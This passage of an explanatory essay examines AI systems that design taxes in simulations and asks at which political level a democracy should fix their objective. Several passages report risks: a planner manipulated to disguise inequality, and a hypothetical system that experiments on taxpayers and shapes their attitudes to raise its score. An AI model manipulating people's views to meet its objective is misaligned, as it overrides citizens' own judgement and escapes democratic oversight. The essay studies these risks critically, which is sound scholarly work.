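In the first and last rows, the weights stay fixed while the tax changes slightly, as in Saez's formula. These rows differ by 14 percentage points because of a detail few readers would notice, whereas the median voter and someone choosing in advance with $\eta = 1$ differed by only three points in the earlier comparison. The middle row would rise to 66% if the objective counted the free time people gain when they work less.

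The choice of objective also changed whether Saez's schedule or the US federal tax scored higher. Saez's schedule did worse than the federal tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers, even though Zheng and colleagues used whichever elasticity gave his formula its best score on each objective. With ten workers, the AI-designed schedules also differed by objective, and tax rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity.

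Citizens would find it hard to notice a badly chosen objective by looking at the tax schedule. In one version of the economy, the planner set its highest marginal rates on middle incomes and low rates just above and below them. Zheng and colleagues say the simulated economies are too complex for them to explain such patterns intuitively. They also warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system. Even if the objective is chosen honestly, the planner may not find the best tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that reinforcement learning methods can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something has gone wrong.

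### Leaving the aim to a language model

In *TaxAgent*, a language model sets monthly tax rates for 50 simulated households over ten years. Language models also decide how much each household works and spends. The researchers judge the results by equality times productivity, which they calculate from people's wealth. In their printed prompt, they give the tax-setting model recent figures for equality and productivity and ask for tax rates that will build "a society that you consider best", but they don't tell it to maximise the product of the two.

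The paper presents one advantage of language models as being able to design policy without contentious welfare calculations. However, the model still has to trade equality against productivity, and the prompt does not state its welfare weights. These depend partly on how a company trained the model, so a new version could change them even if the government's instructions stayed the same.

TaxAgent scored about the same as Saez's formula and the US federal tax for the first 40 months, and higher than both after that. Two other language models produced broadly similar results. The three models may encode similar assumptions about what makes a good society, or the figures in the prompt may have led them all towards the same aim.

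The two simulations also differ on a more basic point, which is how tax affects productivity. With no tax, productivity was lowest in TaxAgent's economy but always highest in the AI Economist's. A high tax that lowers output in one simulation may therefore raise it in the other. Anyone wanting to use either system would have to decide which economy was more realistic, as well as which objective to maximise.

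### Learning what people will vote for

Koster and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing an objective on other people's behalf. Their system, Democratic AI, designs rules for sharing money in a four-player game. One player receives 10 coins every round. The other three each receive a fixed amount, which is the same for all of them and is 10 in some groups and less in others, such as 2 or 4. Players can keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grows by 60% before a referee divides it between them.

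The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 coins each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Richest player receives | Each other player receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
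| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contribute | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, people can keep their coins and still benefit from everyone else's, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule removes this temptation but preserves the original inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in the example gives up 5 coins and gets 2.5 back, so people with the most coins have little reason to contribute.

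To train the AI, Koster and colleagues first collected data from more than 4,000 people who played versions of the game. They used it to build simulated players that imitate how much humans contribute. They also found that people's votes depended most on how much they received relative to the coins they started with. If $d$ is the difference between a player's total payouts under the AI's rule and a rival rule, divided by the coins that player gets each round, then the simulated player votes for the AI's rule with probability

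$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4d}} .$$

The AI's objective was to get as many of these votes as possible, which implies a set of welfare weights. If a player has probability $p$ of voting for the AI's rule, a small extra payment changes that probability in proportion to $p(1-p)$ divided by their starting coins. A coin therefore counts five times as much for a player who starts with 2 coins as for an equally undecided player who starts with 10. But a player who is already 90% likely to vote for the rule counts only 36% as much as one who is 50% likely to and has the same starting coins. Harsanyi's and Rawls's rules don't weight people by how undecided they are, since a person's need for money doesn't depend on whether their vote is in doubt.

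The rule the AI found resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that players get almost nothing back unless they contribute about half of their coins. New groups of people then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a final, paid set of rounds. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one.

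The last result is less secure than the others. In the two most unequal versions of the game, where the poorer players started with 2 or 4 coins, the AI's rule won only 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a share not reliably different from half. In a separate test, 61 people trained for up to an hour to act as referees and earned £2 for each vote they won. Players preferred the AI's rule to the referees' by 63.3% to 36.7%.

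Researchers who use this method still make some of the choices that set the objective, although Koster and colleagues say it relieves them of that burden. The team decided to count votes, selected the rival rules and wrote the formula for the simulated votes. It also had people vote after they had learned how many coins they started with and seen what each rule paid them. Players' votes most closely matched their answers when asked which referee would make them personally better off.

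This makes the game an in-period vote. The researchers could have asked people to choose a rule before assigning the starting coins. Weidinger and colleagues did something similar in their experiment with tree-harvesting assistants, though those assistants didn't set taxes.

### Why the AI could not ignore the richest player

Koster and colleagues trained a second AI without data on how humans contribute. Its simulated players adjusted their contributions in each round to increase their own immediate return. They still voted according to the formula based on human votes, so the two AIs had the same objective and differed only in how their simulated players contributed.

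When starting coins were unequal, the second AI paid most of the fund to the three poorer players and little to the richest. This failed with real people, though it seems a good way to win three votes out of four, because the richest players soon stopped contributing. The fund shrank, and everyone had less, including the poorer players. The second AI's simulated rich players had presumably kept contributing for a return that real people wouldn't accept. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the AI that had learned from human behaviour.

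The first AI won by less in the two most unequal versions, where it got 53.4% of the votes, compared with about two thirds when the poorer players started with 6 coins. The two AIs did equally well when everyone started with the same amount.

The richest player's main protection was the ability to withhold coins. A high elasticity of income protects rich taxpayers in the same way, since a majority that taxes them too heavily loses revenue. But a landowner can't take the land abroad, and someone too ill to work has no income to withhold. The experiment provides little evidence of how the AI would treat a minority that can't withhold anything.

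The reward Koster and colleagues gave the AI also helps minorities. The AI received credit for every vote, so a fourth vote increased its reward even after it had three. If they had rewarded it only for winning a majority, it would have had less incentive to win the fourth player's vote.

Koster and colleagues warn that their method could still lead to a "tyranny of the majority". They think the danger is less acute in this game because, with the starting coins they chose, the advantaged never outnumber the disadvantaged. For other uses, they suggest that designers could add protections for particular groups to the AI's objective, much as laws protect minorities from ordinary votes, but they don't say who should write those protections.

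### When simulated workers elect the planner

The *LLM Economist* combines a welfare formula with elections. A language model plays up to 100 workers, each with an invented biography and a skill level drawn from US census data. Another copy of the model acts as the planner and proposes changes to the tax brackets once a year. The researchers set the planner's objective, which is to maximise the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's pre-tax income.

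As printed, this formula can give a lower score when one worker becomes better off and nobody else becomes worse off. Suppose that there is no tax, utility is the square root of income, and we ignore effort. If a worker's income quadruples, their utility doubles, so their utility divided by income halves and the score falls. To avoid this, the planner would have to fix the weights in advance instead of recalculating them whenever incomes change.

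In some runs, the objective also includes the workers' political opinions. The language model predicts whether a worker with a given biography would be satisfied with the tax, and dissatisfied workers lose utility. One biography describes an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. Under this objective, the AI's schedule scored 93% higher than US federal tax rates, while a schedule that the researchers tuned by trial and error scored 114% higher. These figures depend on which opinions the simulated workers had and how heavily the researchers penalised dissatisfaction, so they can't show that either schedule would be better for Americans.

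The researchers then let the workers elect a planner every year. Candidates published a tax schedule and a short argument for it. In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other. Their utility stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose sharply under some planners and drifted under others. The paper suggests that elections can sometimes do better than a fixed tax because the society tries more schedules.

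The three-worker result resembles what Buchanan and Tullock feared from an unrestricted majority, but it is very weak evidence that people would behave this way. With so few workers, a high rate on one income bracket can amount to a tax on one person, which is much harder to arrange in a country of millions. The paper describes one election run for each number of workers, so we can't tell how often repeated runs would give the same result.

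All the workers and planners also ran on the same language model, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and is small by current standards. Its training data probably included accounts of majorities exploiting minorities, and the model may have been repeating them. The researchers acknowledge that a larger or smaller model could produce different levels of welfare.

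### Simulated taxes and real ones

These systems have set taxes and sharing rules only in simulations and in games that people played for small sums. Zheng and colleagues say it will take widespread consultation to decide how realistic a simulation must be before it can support real policy. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt a rule designed by AI.

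Governments already use computers to analyse and enforce taxes. Finance ministries run microsimulation models, which use data on real households to calculate who would gain or lose from a proposed tax change. Officials propose the change and politicians judge the results, so nobody has to give the model a social welfare function. Tax authorities also use machine learning to find unpaid tax, and the French authority has used it to spot undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. This helps enforce taxes that a legislature has already passed but doesn't involve choosing how much to redistribute.

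An official could also ask a general-purpose language model to suggest a tax schedule, much as TaxAgent does. This takes a few minutes and needs no simulated economy, so it could happen without any public record. Unless the official stated an objective, the advice would depend on welfare weights that neither voters nor ministers had chosen.

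## At which level should a democracy fix an AI tax designer's objective?

A democracy should probably divide the objective between levels. A mistake in the welfare weights will be very hard to correct if the constitution contains the whole objective, but if the objective follows every vote, the tax can change a great deal just because different people turned out. It would be safer to protect a minimum income in the constitution, set the welfare weights in a law that parliament has to renew, and let each parliament accept or reject the resulting tax schedule. This is an inference from the theories and cases discussed so far, since no country seems to have given an AI system this job.

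### Four places to put the weights

A country could entrench a complete objective in its constitution. It could instead put the objective in a law that needs a large majority to change, or in one that expires unless parliament renews it every ten years or so. Each new parliament could vote on its own mandate for the tax designer, much as it votes on a budget. Or the system could learn its objective from how people currently vote, without anyone writing down the weights, as an AI system did in the sharing game that Koster and colleagues designed.

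| Arrangement | Protects minorities? | Responds to changed views? | Corrects mistakes? | Resists capture? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrenched objective | Yes, but only those the weights favour | Very slowly | Very slowly | Badly during drafting, well afterwards |
| Large majority or fixed renewal | Partly | Slowly, or on set dates | Slowly, or on set dates | Fairly well, though a blocking minority can demand favours |
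| Mandate from each parliament | Only through other laws and rights | After each election | Quickly, if anyone notices them | Badly, but the next parliament can undo the damage |
| Learned from current votes | Only if they have something to withhold | Almost at once | Badly, if the error is in how the system reads votes | Badly, because turnout and persuasion change the objective |

Capture here means a small group changes the objective to serve its own interests. The entries are judgements rather than findings. They follow mostly from the fact that whatever stops a selfish majority from changing the weights also stops an honest majority from correcting them.

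A lobby that wants to change an entrenched objective will usually fail, because it needs a very large majority. But a group that controls the drafting can entrench its own weights, much as Hungary's governing parties entrenched their policies with two-thirds laws, and those weights are then hard to remove. If each parliament votes on a mandate, lobbies will probably succeed more often, but the next parliament can reverse their gains. An objective learned from votes has no text to lobby over, though somebody still decides whose votes to count and how to turn them into a score.

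### When the deciding voter changes

The five-person economy shows how much depends on this choice. When everyone votes, the person who would earn £30,000 without a tax decides, and the rate is 50%. Turnout can change that rate even if everyone's earning power and opinions stay the same. If the two richest people stay at home on election day, the person on £20,000 decides, and the rate is 67%. If the two poorest stay at home instead, the person on £50,000 decides, and there is no tax.

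| Who votes | Deciding voter's income | Tax rate | Poorest person ends up with | Richest person ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three poorest | £20,000 | 67% | £22,800 | £43,100 |
| Everyone | £30,000 | 50% | £21,000 | £54,700 |
| Three richest | £50,000 | 0% | £10,000 | £90,000 |

If the objective follows the deciding voter, the tax changes with that voter. An entrenched objective with $\eta = 1$ would keep the tax at 47% in all three cases, because it depends on everyone's income and not on who votes. Entrenching the objective fixes the weights but not the rate, so the tax would still change if incomes changed or if people began to respond more strongly to taxes.

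But suppose the drafters adopt one of the AI Economist's objectives and write "income before tax" where they meant "income after tax", so the rate is 64% instead of 50%. Three of the five people would vote to correct this. If a correction needs a two-thirds majority, the two poorest, who both gain from the mistake, can block it.

People who are more afraid of poverty have a better reason to entrench an objective, even if they expect the drafting to be imperfect. Consider someone who has an equal chance each year of being any of the five people, can't save, and counts the effort of working as a cost. The deciding voter usually has £30,000, but in some years turnout makes it someone with £50,000, and the tax falls to zero. With $\eta = 1$, this person would rather have the tax mistakenly fixed at 64% if it would otherwise fall to zero in more than about one year in six. With square-root utility,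 which implies less fear of poverty, they would prefer the lasting mistake only if the tax would otherwise fall to zero in more than about four years in five.

A two-thirds rule gives only limited protection against unusual turnout. If the two poorest of five people don't vote and the rule counts only votes cast, two of the remaining three can abolish the tax. Requiring two thirds of all members of parliament doesn't solve this, because people who didn't vote in the election had no influence on who holds the seats.

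Fixed renewal has a similar weakness. If parliament sets the weights every ten years and does so just after an election with unusual turnout, the tax could stay at zero for a decade. Requiring two successive parliaments to approve new weights would reduce the risk. Sweden changes its constitution this way, with a general election between the two votes. The requirement would help less where the same people stay home at every election, as poorer Americans tend to do.

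### Why Rawls leaves the difference principle to legislators

Rawls doesn't put his own principle for incomes in the constitution. He imagines people moving through four stages and learning more at each one:

1. In the original position, they choose principles of justice while knowing almost nothing particular about their society.
2. At a constitutional convention, they learn about its resources, level of economic development and political culture, and they choose a constitution that protects equal liberties.
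3. As legislators, they use the full range of economic and social facts to choose policies that satisfy the difference principle.
4. As judges, officials and citizens, they apply the laws to particular cases and know everything, including who they are.

Rawls has two reasons for leaving the difference principle until the third stage. It is often obvious when a government has violated a basic liberty, but reasonable people disagree about economic policies because these depend on disputed theories. Applying the difference principle precisely also takes more information than anyone can expect to have. Rawls thinks we can often say only that a law is not clearly unjust. He therefore accepts a range of policies as equally just, as long as a legislature enacts one of them under a just constitution.

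An AI tax designer does not fit this view well, because its output is one schedule, presented as the best. If Rawls is right that a range of schedules can be just, the program reaches a single schedule only because somebody made choices within that range. For example, the three values of $\eta$ in the British guidance lead to three different tax rates. All three rates might be just, but the program has to use one.

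Rawls later came to see a social minimum, enough for people to make effective use of their basic liberties, as a constitutional essential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*. He still insisted on keeping the difference principle out of the constitution, which implies that courts shouldn't use it to overrule a legislature's economic policies. *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice* attributes this mainly to the difficulty of reaching political agreement on distributive principles. But Rawls didn't leave every other economic question to legislators. He thought that people at the constitutional stage would reject welfare-state capitalism, as *Fair Value and Ownership* (2014) points out.

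Brennan and Buchanan want stricter constitutional limits on taxes because they expect groups to use majority votes to shift the burden onto each other. Rawls's legislators can't do this, since they don't know their own incomes. In a footnote, Rawls distinguishes his four stages, which are part of a moral theory, from *The Calculus of Consent*. We can therefore use the stages to help judge a tax law, but not to decide whether to trust a real parliament to write one.

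The two positions are closer than they first appear. Rawls wants the delegates at the convention to choose the just and workable constitution most likely to lead to just laws. He allows them to know what interests people are liable to have and which political tactics they will use. If majorities regularly ignored the poor, the delegates would have a reason to limit what a majority can do. They would have much less reason to entrench exact weights, because they would lack many of the facts that Rawls thinks legislators need.

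### What can a government delegate?

Governments already let unelected experts make some important economic decisions to meet goals that politicians set. The US Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and the central bank chooses interest rates to achieve them.

The economist Alan Blinder had recently been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and had often defended its independence, when he asked in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) why tax policy should be treated differently from monetary policy. Monetary policy is technical and slow to work, and fighting inflation causes unemployment before it brings any benefit, so politicians facing an election are tempted to delay the fight. Blinder noticed that much of this also applies to tax policy.

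Blinder sketched an independent tax authority, without necessarily advocating it. Congress would decide what to tax, whether to encourage activities such as saving, and what distributional goals to pursue. Experts would then design the details and publish their reasoning. Congress could give them limited powers to make policy, or keep the final decision and vote yes or no on the whole package. It had already used this kind of vote to close military bases, after members could not agree on which ones to close. Blinder also thought Congress should always be able to take back any power it delegated.

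An AI tax designer could do the work of Blinder's experts, but Congress would have to give it a more exact mandate than it gives the Federal Reserve. Blinder notes that two members of the Fed's policy committee can make the same forecasts and still disagree about interest rates, because they attach different moral weights to unemployment and inflation. The committee settles such disagreements by voting. If Congress gave an AI two goals without weights, whoever set up the AI would make the most political part of the decision.

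In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that independent agencies shouldn't be in charge of taxes. He would delegate a policy area to such an agency only if the public broadly agrees on the purpose, governments would otherwise have trouble keeping their promises, and the agency won't have to make big choices about distribution or basic values. His example of a policy area that fails this last test is "Tax and social security".

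Tucker answers Blinder in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. He points out that governments have trouble keeping promises in almost every area, so if that were reason enough to delegate, independent agencies could end up running almost everything. He doesn't accept expertise as reason enough either, because experts can publish advice and let politicians decide.

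His point about expertise applies well to AI. Even if a program designs better taxes than any official, that is a reason to consult it, not to let it set the tax. Using a program also doesn't make a government's promises more credible. If parliament can rewrite the objective by an ordinary vote, taxpayers have no more reason to trust next year's tax than before. Any commitment has to come from rules that make the objective hard to change. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, lists another of his conditions, that people should confidently expect the available policy instruments to work. Taxes that have succeeded only in simulations and small games don't meet this condition.

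If parliament sets the weights, the program doesn't decide whose pound counts for more. This answers part of Tucker's objection, but factual estimates can matter more than the weights. In the earlier comparison, raising the elasticity of income from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the advance rate by 27 percentage points, while raising $\eta$ from 1.0 to 1.5 increased it by six. A ministry that controlled the elasticity estimate could therefore change the tax much more than a parliament choosing $\eta$.

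Tucker accepts that politics and administration cannot be neatly separated. For agencies that meet his tests, he recommends committees in which each member has one vote, partly because open disagreement helps public debate. A tax designer could use a similar committee to estimate the elasticity. If its members published their separate estimates, parliament could see how much the proposed tax depended on which estimate was used.

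To avoid distributional choices, the program could propose only changes that leave nobody worse off. It wouldn't need welfare weights, but this rule would settle very little. In the five-person economy, if the current tax rate is between 0% and 75%, any change makes somebody worse off, so the program would have to leave the rate unchanged. With several tax brackets, it might find a few improvements that everyone could accept. Anyone who thought the existing distribution was unfair would still object to using it as the starting point.

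### What changes when a program pursues the objective

A parliament that uses an AI tax designer has to be much more explicit about what it wants. Blinder complained that Congress reveals its distributional goals only through the tax laws it passes, which often add up to an "unprincipled and inconsistent hodgepodge". He thought politicians might become more accountable if they had to state these goals. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, see the same benefit in AI. Most people couldn't follow the technical details of such a system, but they could debate what its objective should be.

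However, politicians who can agree on a tax rate might find it harder to agree on a statement that a pound for one voter counts three times as much as a pound for another, even if their existing tax already implies something similar.

Mökander and Schroeder are mainly concerned with what could go wrong if an AI tax system works as intended. They imagine a country that broadly agrees to reduce economic inequality. Its government gives an AI system this goal, lets it set tax rates, exemptions and credits, and supplies it with detailed data on people's finances, attitudes and behaviour. The system tries different taxes on the population, observes how people respond, and keeps adjusting the taxes. Unlike the AI Economist, this system would experiment on real taxpayers. Mökander and Schroeder don't recommend it, and they admit that such broad agreement is very unlikely.

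They argue that the system would exclude values that compete with equality, such as individual freedom, and override citizens' own sense of what they owe each other. It would also use what it learned about people to shape their attitudes, and so would start to influence society's goals as well as how to achieve them. Because none of this requires a malfunction, they doubt that audits and transparency rules would be enough to prevent it.

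An AI tax designer can undermine values that its objective leaves out. Suppose two people each have £20,000 after tax, but one is disabled and spends £8,000 of it on care. Parliament then gives that person a tax allowance worth £2,000. A program designed to equalise after-tax incomes would score higher by abolishing the allowance, because the allowance raises the disabled person's income to £22,000. An official would probably notice the problem and object. The program would keep the allowance only if its objective included the cost of care or a fixed rule protected the allowance.

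Parliament could add care costs to the objective, but the next omission might be harder to spot. Mökander and Schroeder also point out that laws have always been softer in practice because officials use discretion and enforcement is uneven. If a program pursued the same aims exactly, people might find they had never been very comfortable with them. A mistake in a formula would also affect every taxpayer at once.

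The danger that an AI tax designer will change people's attitudes depends on how much freedom it has. The danger is serious if the system can vary taxes continuously and study how each group reacts, but much smaller if it proposes one schedule a year, uses only economic data, and can't experiment on taxpayers. An objective learned from current votes makes the danger worse, because the system can then raise its score by changing voters' attitudes as well as by finding a tax they already like.

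Fixing the goal and automating everything else would also remove a useful chance for people to change their minds. Someone might support the difference principle until they see that it requires a 75% tax, or support a lower tax until they see how little it leaves the poorest person. In ordinary politics, seeing such results can lead legislators to reconsider the goal, but a program that applies its answer immediately changes the tax before anyone can object. This is a good reason for parliament to approve the tax schedule even after it has approved the weights.

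### How to divide the objective

Some parts of the objective depend much more than others on changing facts. A ban on taxing people because of who they are makes sense in almost any economy, so it belongs in the constitution. Welfare weights express a judgement that can last for years but people may want to revise, so they could go in a law that two successive parliaments must approve and then renew at fixed intervals. The tax schedule depends on the latest incomes and estimates, so parliament should review it every year.

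Suppose the constitution of the five-person economy guarantees everybody at least £15,000 after tax and caps the linear tax at 60%. The lowest tax that can pay for the guarantee is about 19%, so if the deciding voter's income moved between £20,000 and £50,000, the tax could range from 19% to 60% instead of from zero to 67%. The law on weights would reduce the swings further. With $\eta = 1$, the program would propose 47%, and a new majority that wanted a very different rate would have to change that law first.

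The level of the guarantee is hard to choose. A guarantee of £20,000 would require a tax of about 44%, and the choice of weights would then make little difference. The guarantee could also become impossible to honour, because if the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.25, no linear tax could give the poorest person more than about £17,800. This supports Rawls's view that a constitution shouldn't settle questions that depend on detailed economic facts.

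Linking the guarantee to other people's incomes would help, but it could still be too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a third of the median market income as one possible minimum. In the five-person economy this is £10,000, which the poorest person would earn without any tax. A constitution might do better to guarantee enough to live on and leave the exact amount to the law on weights. Later parliaments could then set the amount too low, however, and courts would have to decide when they had.

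If members of parliament can amend each rate when they vote on the schedule, they can override the weights without admitting it, but if they can only vote yes or no, they may have little choice. To address this, the program could offer several schedules that all comply with the law. For instance, the law could allow any value of $\eta$ from 1.0 to 1.5, and parliament could choose between rates of 47%, 51% and 53%. This would be close to Rawls's idea that a legislature chooses within a range of just policies. If parliament rejected them all, the previous schedule could continue, so a majority couldn't abolish the tax by refusing to agree.

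A majority could still work around the weights by cutting benefits or raising a sales tax that falls more heavily on the poor. To prevent this, the weights would have to apply to taxes and benefits together, which makes the program's task much harder. In Britain, where Parliament can repeal any law by a simple majority, a law setting the weights would also depend mostly on politicians' willingness to respect it.

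Dividing the objective could make it harder for voters to know whom to blame. Tucker worries that people can't vote out unelected officials, and the same is true of a program. If a tax turned out badly, ministers could blame the weights, the parliament that set the weights could blame the elasticity estimate, and the experts could blame the program. To prevent this, the government would need to publish each choice, and who made it, before parliament voted on the tax.
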